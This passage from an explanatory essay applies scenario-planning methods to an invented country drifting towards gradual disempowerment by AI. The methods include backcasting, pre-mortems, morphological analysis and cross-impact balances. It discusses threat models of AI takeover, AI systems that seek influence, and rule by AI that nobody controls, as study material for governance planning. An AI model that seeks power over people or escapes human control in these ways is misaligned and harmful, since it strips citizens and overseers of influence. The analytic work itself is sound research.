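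It is easy to make the same mistake in the invented country. If firms do replace their clerks on a large scale, AI has probably turned out cheaper and more reliable than the analyst assumed, so the later steps should be given higher probabilities than seemed right at the start.

People also hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent. An estimate of 80 percent seems suitably cautious, but the effect compounds across steps. The six-step story has a 26 percent chance of coming true at 80 percent per step and a 74 percent chance at 95 percent. A list of stages can also include unnecessary ones. For example, the treasury might tax AI profits because AI companies have a lot of money, even if wage tax revenue holds up. The end state then does not depend on a fall in wage tax revenue, and multiplying by the probability of that fall makes the end state look too unlikely.

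Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, because the product of correct conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that all the steps happen. But an analyst can split almost any outcome into stages, as Arbital notes, including the opposite outcome. Suppose that citizens keep their leverage only if six safeguards hold, among them independent courts and a free press, and that each has an 80 percent chance of holding if the previous ones do. Citizens then have a 26 percent chance of keeping their leverage. If the analyst also treats the six-step story as the only way to lose it, the chance of losing it is 26 percent too. The two figures should add up to 100 percent, so the analyst has overlooked some routes, set some probabilities too low, or both. Calculating the probability of both outcomes is a quick way to check for such errors.

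*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error, in which a long list of alternative routes can make an outcome look too likely. If each of twenty independent routes has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 64 percent. If the true figure for each is 1 percent, that chance is only 18 percent. Hardly anyone can tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance of something that has never happened, so an author who wants to frighten people can do so by adding more routes.

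### The dispute over putting numbers on scenarios

Scenario planners have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Megan Crawford, drawing on earlier reviews of the field, describes three main approaches, based on plausibility, preference or probability. Shell's planners took the plausibility approach and avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. They reasoned that probabilities require a complete list of possible outcomes, which planners cannot make because some futures have not been imagined.

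Opponents of numbers also worry about false precision. Montgomery and Nelson recall that Yudkowsky once gave a 90 percent chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He later called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. Derbyshire and colleagues think the deeper problem is that a probability depends on what people know when they assign it. A low probability may mean that an outcome is unlikely or just that people know little about it, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

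A low probability estimate can also lead planners to drop a scenario. Montgomery and Nelson argue that people tend to round very small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI and the American aviation regulator received warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons but did not act on them because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson therefore see value in "possibilistic" thinking, which focuses on how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is.

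The other side replies that readers supply probabilities anyway. Montgomery and Nelson accept this, despite their sympathy for possibilistic thinking. They point out that without estimates, decision-makers can still fix on one scenario or treat some as more likely than others, swayed by fear and vivid detail. According to research they cite, 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for such an attack encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. Overestimating a small probability can do as much harm as underestimating it. Their other example is from 2003, when American leaders treated even a 1 percent chance that Iraq had dangerous weapons as a certainty.

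Refusing to give a number does not remove the judgement from a decision either. Suppose a public fund to keep the invented country's parliament independent of AI companies costs 1 billion, and would prevent a loss of 20 billion if the disempowered end state would otherwise arrive. A minister who rejects the fund purely because of its cost has in effect judged the chance of that end state to be below 5 percent, even if she says nobody can know the future. Her critics could challenge that figure if she stated it. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning for AI because forecasts have been unreliable, but it also expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will still have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

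Both sides have a good case, but often about different things. The objection to false precision is strongest against giving a probability to a whole detailed story, because with enough detail that probability is tiny and almost useless to a government. End states are where hidden judgements are most open to objection, since governments spend money to prevent those outcomes. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the choice between the two camps and call for richer combinations of plausibility and probability, though they describe their proposals as tentative.

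One such combination would suit the invented country. The analyst writes the story of the failed strike without a probability and uses it to find causes that people have missed. She then gives the disempowered end state a probability range, perhaps 10 to 40 percent, and explains that it rests mainly on a comparison with oil states and that she has no example of an economy run by AI. Derbyshire and colleagues note that current risk assessment frameworks require analysts to state how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. She also keeps at least one scenario that everyone considers unlikely, so that nobody can treat it as impossible. Some ministers will find the range too wide, but nobody knows enough to justify a narrower one.

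## Reasoning backwards from a disempowered society

Many routes can lead to the same end state, too many to write a scenario for each. In backcasting, the analyst specifies a future, works back towards the present, and asks at each date what must already have happened. This is a good way to find conditions that several routes share.

### From desired futures to feared ones

Backcasting developed in energy policy in the 1970s, when critics of demand forecasts wanted to ask what energy system a society should have and how to get there. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method. He defined it as concerned with "how desirable futures can be obtained" rather than which futures are likely (quoted in a post by the consultancy Cynefin Co, 2012). The analyst works back from a desirable end point to see whether it is physically feasible and which policies it would need. In *Futures under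 glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for changes that take 20 to 100 years. At 19 years away, 2045 falls just short of that range.

Suppose a country wants to stop burning coal by 2045, and a replacement power station takes ten years to plan and build. Work on the last station must begin by 2035, so the country must have found sites for all of them by then. If there are too few suitable sites, the goal is not feasible as stated.

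New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends backcasting when planners don't know how to reach a desired future or whether they can. It warns that people can be too optimistic even when they work backwards, and that the method doesn't support creative thinking. It therefore advises planners to explore a range of futures first, so that they don't choose one that merely extends the present.

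The same reasoning works for a future that people want to avoid, and environmental researchers have used it this way. A missing condition then counts as a safeguard instead of an obstacle. A feared end state can be harder to define than a goal like closing the coal plants, because people who agree that disempowerment would be bad may be imagining quite different societies.

### What disempowerment means

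The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Some power over people is legitimate, and Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. Incapacitation is people losing the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

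People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, but humanity is largely disenfranchised because AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. In the invented country, a generous basic income might prevent incapacitation without increasing citizens' influence over the government. An analyst would therefore ask who controls food and housing when working back from incapacitation, and who controls decisions when working back from disenfranchisement.

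Bales's definition of disenfranchisement also excludes rule by a human dictator, which many people would call disempowerment. He is concerned with humanity as a whole, so a country where one dictator makes every decision still has human influence, even if the other citizens have none. The end state for the invented country, in which citizens have little leverage, is broader. It includes rule by a few owners of AI companies as well as rule by AI systems that nobody controls. The worked example below keeps this end state because citizens would have reason to fear both.

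He also distinguishes power *over* someone, which comes at that person's expense if it is illegitimate, from power *to* do things, which need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains wealth, and her patients gain too. So AI systems could become able to do most of the country's work without its citizens losing anything. A backcast has to identify where the gain in capability leads to a loss of influence.

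Bales writes about takeovers, in which AI systems actively seize power. He sets aside cases where many systems with modest goals disempower people through their combined effects, because he thinks modelling them would need a separate paper. Gradual disempowerment is such a case. His definitions are still useful for studying it, but he is discussing takeovers when he concludes that radical disempowerment is most plausible on strong and speculative assumptions about AI.

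### Working back from 2045

Analysts need to define the end state with thresholds before they can work back from it. Suppose that by 2045 AI systems do more than half of the work in the invented country, taxes on AI profits supply more than half of public revenue, and no election, strike or court case can reverse a major government decision.

Three routes could lead to this end state. In the "drift" route, ministries replace their clerks with AI one office at a time until they depend on the suppliers, and no new government can change course without stopping benefit payments. In the "emergency" route, parliament hands its powers to an automated administration during a war and can't get them back. In the "foreign company" route, one firm from abroad comes to run most public services.

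The analyst also has to assume how quickly things can change. Suppose that AI's share of work can rise by at most 20 percentage points in five years. To exceed 50 percent in 2045, it must exceed 30 percent in 2040 and 10 percent in 2035, but it could still be zero in 2030. Suppose also that ministries take at least five years to lose the last staff who could run their services without AI. The table follows from these assumptions and the three routes.

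| Year | Needed on every listed route | Needed on one route only |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | AI does over 50% of work; AI profits supply over half of revenue; nobody can run public services without the AI suppliers | Drift: strikes no longer close offices. Emergency: an automated administration holds parliament's powers. Foreign company: one firm runs most services |
| 2040 | AI does over 30% of work; a tax on AI profits is in force; ministries have stopped training staff who could take over | Drift: AI handles most benefit claims. Emergency: the law lets parliament transfer its powers in wartime. Foreign company: the firm has won its first large contracts |
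| 2035 | AI does over 10% of work; ministries are free to let their backup staff go | Drift: ministries leave clerks' posts empty. Foreign company: foreign firms may bid for core services |
| 2030 | No lasting rule obliges ministries to keep human backup staff | None |

Although the routes are distinct in 2045, they are impossible to tell apart in 2030, so a government that waits to see which one it is on will have less time to act. Planners can also use the dates to derive warning signals for an adaptive policy pathway, a planned sequence of policies with the conditions for switching between them agreed in advance.

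Every row includes human backup staff because each route depends on there being none. If officials could still run the services, a new government could refuse the AI suppliers' terms, parliament could take back its emergency powers, and the state could end the foreign company's contract.

An intervention blocks the most when it targets a condition that all routes share. Suppose drift has a 10 percent chance, the other two routes have 5 percent each, and no two can happen together. The end state then has a 20 percent chance. Banning wartime transfers of power lowers this to 15 percent at best. A lasting rule on backup staff could lower it to zero if it always worked. Even if the rule worked only half the time on each route, the chance would fall to 10 percent, the same as if the government blocked drift completely. Blocking a single route may also achieve less than it seems to, because a ministry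 that can't hire the foreign company may buy AI systems from a domestic one and drift instead.

But not every shared condition is a good place to intervene. All three routes require a tax on AI profits, because the end state is defined to include its revenue. Parliament could technically prevent the end state by abolishing the tax, but citizens would still have little influence and would lose the money as well. Limiting AI's share of work would also block every route, but the country would lose the benefits of cheap and fast services. The backup rule is more attractive because it has few drawbacks by comparison and protects what people are afraid of losing.

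The table also covers only the routes that somebody thought of. A colleague might add a fourth, in which a human government uses AI for surveillance and rigs elections. Such a government could keep thousands of capable officials and still ignore its citizens, so the backup rule would not stop it. If this route has a 5 percent chance, the risk of disempowerment is still 5 percent even with a perfect backup rule. An analyst can be sure that a condition is necessary only if it follows from the definition of the end state or from a firm limit, such as how fast work can change. Any other condition shared by the listed routes might not apply to a new one.

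The speed limits need the same scrutiny. If AI's share of work could rise by 30 percentage points in five years, it would have to exceed only 20 percent in 2040, and there would be no minimum for 2035. Someone who expects AI to spread quickly will find fewer necessary conditions at the early dates, and a government that relied on the slower limit might wrongly believe it was safe.

One way to check a backward scenario is to forecast forwards as well. The futurist Andy Hines describes a project that began with scenarios for 2090, worked back to 2060 and then to 2035, and then forecast from 2035 to 2060 to compare the plausibility of the two versions. In the invented country, forecasting from 2035 might raise the possibility of a long computer failure in 2037 that stops benefit payments, infuriates voters and leads ministries to hire their clerks back. The backward pass missed this possibility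 because it involved considering only what had to go wrong.

### Why a good chain is not a likely one

Working backwards can show that an end state can't be reached by a certain date. If AI does only 15 percent of the work in 2040, the invented country can't reach the end state by 2045, provided the speed limit is right. Working backwards can also set an upper limit on a probability, by the conjunction rule. An analyst who sees a 15 percent chance that ministries will stop training backup staff by 2040 can't consistently give the three routes a combined chance of 20 percent.

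Reasoning backwards can't show that the end state is likely. A country where AI does 35 percent of the work in 2040 may be heading for disempowerment, or for a future in which citizens vote on how to spend the proceeds. Seeing a necessary condition occur is more worrying if that condition was unlikely to begin with. If the end state D requires the condition C, the chance of D once C has occurred is P(D) divided by P(C). If D had a 20 percent chance, as before, seeing C raises it only to 25 percent when C had an 80 percent chance of occurring, but to 80 percent when C had a 25 percent chance. The most useful warning signs are therefore conditions that D requires and that rarely occur without it.

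People may forget this because an outcome seems more likely once they have assumed it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read accounts of historical, political and clinical cases. Those who were told how a case ended judged that ending more probable than did those who were not told. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. One explanation is that people who know an outcome look for its causes, and finding a good causal story makes the outcome seem inevitable.

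In backcasting, people write that causal story. Knowing that the outcome is imaginary may weaken the effect, but a group that spends a day explaining how citizens lost their leverage will probably find the loss easier to believe afterwards. Group members can write down how likely they think the loss is before they start, then explain any change at the end. They can also spend the next day working back from a 2045 in which citizens have kept their leverage. If that future comes to seem just as inevitable, they have reason to trust the feeling of inevitability less.

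### A workshop that began from hopeful futures

RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, tried backcasting on AI at a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop as a pilot. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, and most already had a connection with one of the organisers.

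The organisers chose two desirable futures set in 2045 rather than doomsday scenarios. In "Rising Choir", robots do over 95 percent of daily tasks, the world economy is twenty times larger, and an AI tool collects the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly. In "The Singularis", people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, and everyone works about ten hours a week. The organisers gave each future to one group, whose members imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how the world got there. A professional journalist then interviewed each group's spokesperson as if the book had just come out.

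In the morning, the Singularis group proposed a fairly concrete route, in which patients ask for AI implants to treat chronic diseases, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually turn into enhancements. The Rising Choir group mostly disputed its scenario, including the twentyfold growth. Over lunch, the participants heard three historical case studies, which covered technologies that displaced workers; the slow spread of electricity and the stock market bubbles around new technologies; and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Both groups then revised their routes and took a broader view of institutions and policy.

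Lempert and colleagues think the history helped bring about this change, but the afternoon was also the groups' second attempt at the same task, and they might have moved on from the details without any history. The workshop had no formal evaluation that could separate these explanations. Lempert and colleagues suggest surveying participants before and after, analysing what they say, and comparing workshops with and without the case studies. They would also let participants write their own scenarios, even if that takes a second day. They would support the scenarios with more detail and data, and invite a wider range of people, including members of marginalised communities.

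Although the participants started from hopeful futures, they worried that dependence on a few AI providers could create risks for the whole economy. Some suggested that governments might eventually regulate AI services as essential utilities. In the invented country, dependence on a few providers also appeared on every route to the disempowered end state.

Some people who work on gradual disempowerment also think it is most useful to work back from a positive future that is coherent and feasible. They argue that it helps to ask what the world would have to look like in two or three years for things to be going well. They expect a trade-off, since the most attractive futures are often the least feasible. In Rising Choir, for example, citizens have plenty of influence although robots do nearly everything, but participants doubted that anyone could get there.

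This advice is worth taking because working back from a feared end state produces a list of things to prevent, and a government could prevent all of them and still not know what to aim for. Suppose the invented country instead works back from a 2045 in which AI does most of the work, AI profits fund the state and citizens' leverage is strong. Strikes no longer stop anything, so that leverage has to come from something else, possibly a public fund that receives the tax on AI profits and can spend it only with voters' consent. Citizens would have to win control of the fund while the economy still needs their work, perhaps by 2035. Such a fund appears in none of the three routes to disempowerment, so the government would probably not have thought of it by working back from them alone.

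The weakness of the hopeful version is that starting from success makes it easy to assume opponents will give way. The AI companies in the invented country have strong reasons to fight the fund. A group with time for both versions should use the feared future to look for ways the desired one could fail.

### Pre-mortems

A group that has settled on a plan can look for such failures with a pre-mortem, in which it assumes that the plan has already failed and lists the reasons. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones that would normally be impolitic to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them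 all. The manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak. In one session, on software for planning military air campaigns, a man who had kept silent through a long earlier meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention. In another session, an executive imagined that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest in it faded when the chief executive retired.

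Officials in the invented country could run a pre-mortem on the rule on backup staff. They would imagine that it is 2045, parliament passed the rule in 2030, and nobody can run the benefits office without AI. One official writes that the backup staff existed on paper but never practised. Another writes that the finance ministry cut their budget every year because nothing had gone wrong, and a third that the AI supplier changed its systems so often that the training was always out of date. Parliament could respond by requiring the staff to run the office by hand for one week each year. A pre-mortem takes an hour, but it gives an unordered list of weaknesses in one plan. In a backcast, analysts arrange conditions by date and look for those that different routes share.

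Advocates of pre-mortems often cite a figure of 30 percent, which Klein attributes to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein says that imagining an event has already happened increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons" for outcomes by 30 percent. *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, reports instead that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, and that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. If that is right, the study does not show that people identified reasons more correctly. A longer list is useful if it contains the reason that matters, but it may only add bad guesses.

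Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later compared pre-mortems with other ways of evaluating a plan in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to the summary in *The premortem*, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When they went on to think of solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Planners often are, but a change in confidence doesn't show that anyone judged the plan more accurately.

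The most relevant experiment in the chapter is by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), because it compared people's answers with what had happened in a real case. The researchers trained teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem method, then gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they more often found the unexpected ones that had caused trouble in the real case.

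People who identify a risk may not act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons involved games being too complex, but few teams simplified their designs.

Pre-mortems may also lead people to overlook their own part in a failure. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports a series of studies in which the technique reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. Officials in the invented country might likewise blame the AI supplier and foreign competition for the loss of the backup staff, and leave out the budget cuts they approved themselves.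 Inviting the clerks' union to the session would make the cuts harder to leave out.

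## Building scenarios from combinations of factors

Combination methods depend less on imagination than backcasts and pre-mortems, which cover only the futures and failures that participants think of. An analyst names the factors that matter and the states each could take, lists every combination, and removes those that make no sense. The remaining combinations may include futures that nobody would have thought to write a story about.

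### Morphological analysis

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis and promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974. Tom Ritchey, of the Swedish Morphological Society, writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that Zwicky applied it to subjects as different as rocket engines, the classification of astronomical objects and the law of space travel. Ritchey has since used a computer-aided version on policy problems such as civil defence.

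The analyst checks every pair of states from different factors and removes any combination containing a pair that couldn't exist together. Suppose the analyst decides that a government can't get most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits while people still do most of the work. That pair occurs in four of the invented country's sixteen combinations, one for each mix of leverage and opposition, so twelve remain. The twelve include both versions of the disempowered end state, as well as the hopeful 2045 in which AI does most of the work but citizens have strong leverage.

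A panel can read through sixteen combinations without a method, but ten factors with three states each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The panel can instead compare the states in pairs. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with nine pairs of states, which makes 405 judgements. At a minute each, these would take less than seven hours, while judging every combination would take about 120 working days. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) explains that the number of combinations multiplies with every new factor, whereas the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of factors. In his 2022 overview, *General Morphological Analysis*, he says that comparing pairs typically removes 90 or even 99 percent of combinations. Removing 99 percent here would still leave about 590, far more than a government could plan for.

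A panel can exclude a pair if its two states logically contradict each other. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme in the mid-1990s, for example, placing shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. A pair may also conflict with what people know about the world, as a plan to prevent earthquakes would. The panel may also exclude a pair on moral grounds, because it finds the result unacceptable. This is risky in a study of disempowerment, because a panel that ruled out weak leverage for violating democratic principles would exclude the scenario it was meant to discuss.

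The analyst could be wrong to exclude the pair in the invented country, since it is not logically contradictory. A small country that is home to a company selling AI worldwide might tax that company's profits heavily while its own people still do most of the local work. This case would be worth keeping because it would help show whether a government neglects citizens when it needs their work but not their taxes.

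Morphological analysis also doesn't show the direction of influence. As Ritchey points out, the panel decides whether two states are compatible, not whether one leads to the other. AI work is compatible with both organised and dispersed opposition, so the analyst keeps both combinations and has no reason to expect one more than the other.

### Cross-impact balances

In cross-impact methods, experts judge how the factors influence each other. Gordon and Hayward's original 1968 version calculated probable scenarios from these judgements. Critics objected to basing complex calculations on rough opinions. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances (CIB) in 2001 to overcome practical difficulties like this, using arithmetic simple enough to check by hand.

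As Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains, experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. They judge both directions separately, so ten factors with three states need 810 scores instead of 405 judgements. The analyst then picks a scenario and adds up the influences on each state. This sum is the state's impact score:

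θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the experts' score for how much that state favours state l of factor j. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state scores at least as high as each alternative.

The table gives invented scores for three of the country's factors. Rows show the source of an influence and columns show its target.

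| | Human work | Wage revenue | Strong leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | – | +2 | +1 |
| Wage revenue | 0 | – | +1 |
| Strong leverage | +1 | 0 | – |

Each score changes sign for the opposite state. For example, human work favours wage revenue by 2, so it hinders AI-profit revenue by 2. AI work does the reverse.

In the all-human combination, strong leverage gives human work a score of 1 and AI work a score of −1. Human work gives wage revenue 2 and AI profits −2. Human work and wage revenue each add 1 to strong leverage, for a total of 2, compared with −2 for weak leverage. Every chosen state scores higher than its alternative, so the combination is consistent.

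The disempowered combination is also consistent. Weak leverage favours AI doing the work, AI doing the work favours funding the state from AI profits, and both of these favour weak leverage. The other six combinations fail because leverage is the only influence on work and work is the only influence on revenue, so all three must match. The hopeful 2045 fails because strong leverage scores −2 when AI does the work and AI profits fund the state.

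CIB can also uncover indirect effects. Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both combinations, although neither influences the other directly.

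### Adding an opposition

The three-factor version leaves out resistance, an omission Jedlička criticised in scenarios of gradual disempowerment. Suppose the experts add opposition as a fourth factor. They judge that AI work favours organised opposition by 2, because people who lose their jobs have a reason to organise, and that human work favours dispersed opposition by 2. Organised opposition favours strong leverage by k and hinders weak leverage by the same amount. Dispersed opposition has no effect.

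The all-human state remains consistent with a dispersed opposition. The disempowered state now includes an organised opposition, and its fate depends on k.

| k | Score of strong leverage | Score of weak leverage | Disempowered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | Consistent |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Consistent, by a tie |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | Inconsistent |

Two of the sixteen combinations are consistent when k is 1 or 2, as before, but only the all-human state is consistent when k is 3. Two of the experts could therefore agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions about whether disempowerment can last, if one set k to 2 and the other to 3.

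Weimer-Jehle also describes a procedure called succession, in which the analyst keeps switching inconsistent factors to their highest-scoring states until nothing changes. If k is 3 and the country starts out disempowered, citizens first regain their leverage, then work returns to people, and finally revenue returns to wages and the opposition disperses, much as in a successful revolt. But work returns to people only because the experts scored strong leverage as favouring human work by 1. If they had scored this influence as 0, because citizens with strong leverage might be happy to let AI do the work, succession would stop after the first step, in the hopeful 2045.

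A high value of k is hard to justify. In this matrix, opposition organises only once AI does most of the work, so k measures how much leverage people can gain by organising when their strikes no longer stop anything. They could still win an election, which might justify a 2. Anyone who proposes a 3, the top of the usual scale, should be able to explain where that much power would come from.

Kulveit and colleagues might also dispute the judgement that AI work favours organised opposition, since they expect AI to help the state influence how people behave. If AI work favours dispersed opposition instead, the disempowered state is consistent whatever the value of k, because there is no organised opposition to make a difference. Jedlička's disagreement with them is therefore largely about two scores. CIB can't show who is right, but it lets both sides argue about something much more specific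 than whether people would resist.

CIB adds up influences one pair at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on a third factor. A clerks' strike, for example, works only while the country still needs clerks. The effect of opposition on leverage therefore depends on whether people or AI do the work, but an ordinary CIB matrix uses a single value, k, for both cases. Morphological analysis has a similar limitation because it checks whether factors are compatible in pairs. AI work, strong leverage and dispersed opposition pass that check, but all three together are hard to explain, because citizens who neither work nor organise have few ways to put pressure on a government.

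Experts can also count the same influence twice. Ritchey warns against adding a direct link between two factors that are connected only through a third. In the invented matrix, human work strengthens leverage directly and also through wage revenue. The direct link makes sense if it stands for strikes. If the experts were thinking of taxes again, the direct link's score should be 0, and the disempowered state would become inconsistent at k = 2 instead of 3.

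### An early survey of AI futures

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a variation of morphological analysis to AI. It describes the future in 14 dimensions, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, competition between countries, and corporate governance. The paper counts 47 possible conditions within these dimensions, though its table lists 46. The conditions form 15,116,544 combinations.

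The researchers asked people at AI companies, universities, government bodies and research groups to rate each condition. They received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. Some respondents came from popular online forums and conferences and had only basic knowledge of the subject. A fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities jump abruptly, had the highest average impact, at 88 out of 100. An AI arms race scored 86 and AI systems that seek influence scored 84. Structural risk scored 61 for its likelihood of being the dominant risk, close to misuse at 62 but below technical failure at 74. Its impact score of 58 was the lowest of the three.

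These likelihoods are not ordinary probabilities, because Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate every condition independently. On average, respondents gave 42 percent to advanced AI arriving in less than 20 years, 66 percent to 20 to 40 years and 43 percent to more than 40 years. Only one of these can be true, yet they add up to 151 percent. The ratings are also four years old. The paper's examples of surprising progress were systems from 2022, such as DeepMind's Gato, so its timelines are mainly of historical interest.

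To build scenarios, the researchers gave each pair of conditions the average of its two separate ratings, then used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,120 pairs into four groups. (Forty-six conditions form only 981 distinct pairs across different dimensions, so some pairs were probably in the data twice.) They named the resulting scenarios as follows:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI remains weak, and advanced systems take more than 40 years to arrive.
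- *Accelerating Change*: AI monopolies take power from nation states, and technology moves faster than institutions can manage.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general abilities emerge from many simpler AI systems communicating with each other.
- *Emergence*: a non-Western country makes a sudden breakthrough during an arms race.

*Accelerating Change* is the scenario closest to gradual disempowerment, and its main danger is structural. Kilian and colleagues considered it one of the more plausible futures, and they considered *Emergence* less likely but more harmful.

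The averaging is the weakest part of the method. In the paper's own example, artificial general intelligence has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. But by the conjunction rule, a pair can't be more likely than either of its parts. An average also doesn't measure whether two conditions are compatible. If experts in the invented country gave human work and AI-profit revenue 50 percent each, the pair would also get 50 percent, even if the same experts thought the combination impossible. The clusters therefore group pairs with similar ratings, whether or not those pairs support each other.

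Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite a later version of this study as an application of cross-impact analysis. But the study omits the most important step of CIB, judging how one condition affects another. Its respondents rated conditions one at a time. Koessler and Schuett encourage AI companies to use cross-impact analysis but more strongly recommend the Delphi technique, which collects expert forecasts.

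### Simulated experts and shocks

Scoring a CIB matrix properly is slow. Fifteen factors with three states each require 1,890 scores, and experts may not have time for them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a language model score a matrix on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

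A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts in fields such as energy policy, infrastructure and public behaviour. They were instructed to challenge each other and not to agree too quickly. They chose 15 factors, defined three states for each, and agreed on every score and their confidence in it. A computer then simulated 10,000 pathways. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders, chose one of the pathways, and a third panel turned it into figures for energy models. Readers can look up the reason for any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

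Ross and Ross argue that simulated panels can produce new scenarios in days instead of months. This would help with a number like k, since an analyst could repeat the discussion a hundred times and see how often the panel chose 3. But five characters played by one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors. A hundred repetitions would measure how much the model's answers vary, which could be very little even if they were all wrong. Ross and Ross suggest that several different models could be used instead, and they allow human experts to intervene at any stage. Human checks matter even more in a study of disempowerment, because part of the question is whether people rely too much on AI systems' judgement.

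The simulated workshop also included the kind of rule needed for the clerks' strike. It strengthens the effect of fast permits on building the electricity grid by one point when public acceptance is high. Experts in the invented country could likewise set k at 3 while work is mostly human and reduce it to 1 when AI takes over the work. But each such rule requires another judgement, and with enough rules hardly anyone could check the matrix by hand.

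Ross and Ross treat scores as uncertain. They convert the panel's confidence in each score into a standard deviation, from 0.2 for very high confidence to 1.5 for the lowest, and draw a new matrix at random for each run. Suppose the experts in the invented country set k at 1, and the analyst draws only k from a normal distribution. The disempowered state is consistent in about 75 percent of draws if the experts have the lowest confidence in k, and in practically all of them if they have very high confidence. This is more informative than a verdict of consistent or inconsistent because it shows how much the result depends on a doubtful score.

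In a second preprint, *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) tries to separate the reasons why pathways diverge. He uses the same German data and simulates 500 pathways for each of several set-ups. One adds an unusually strong disturbance in 2030, and another adds only ordinary random shocks. He also compares alternative matrices that represent different views of how the world works, and tests what happens when the scores are uncertain and become more so over time. In most set-ups hardly any pathways end with high emissions, but with uncertain scores 2.8 percent do, an outcome that an analyst relying on the experts' central scores would have overlooked.

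Ross says that 2.8 percent is a share of simulated runs, not the probability of high emissions. The figure depends on choices such as how quickly the uncertainty grows. He also warns economists not to mistake these pathways for a tested model of how societies change, and describes them as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold".

Even a pathway of this sort is a sequence of states that leaves out the people and decisions connecting them. *Polyscene* (2026) instead builds scenarios from events that actors cause and the states that result. For the invented country, such a scenario would include who abolished the clerks' posts and what the union did next. CIB could still help check whether the state of society at the end of that scenario would last.

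### The choice of factors

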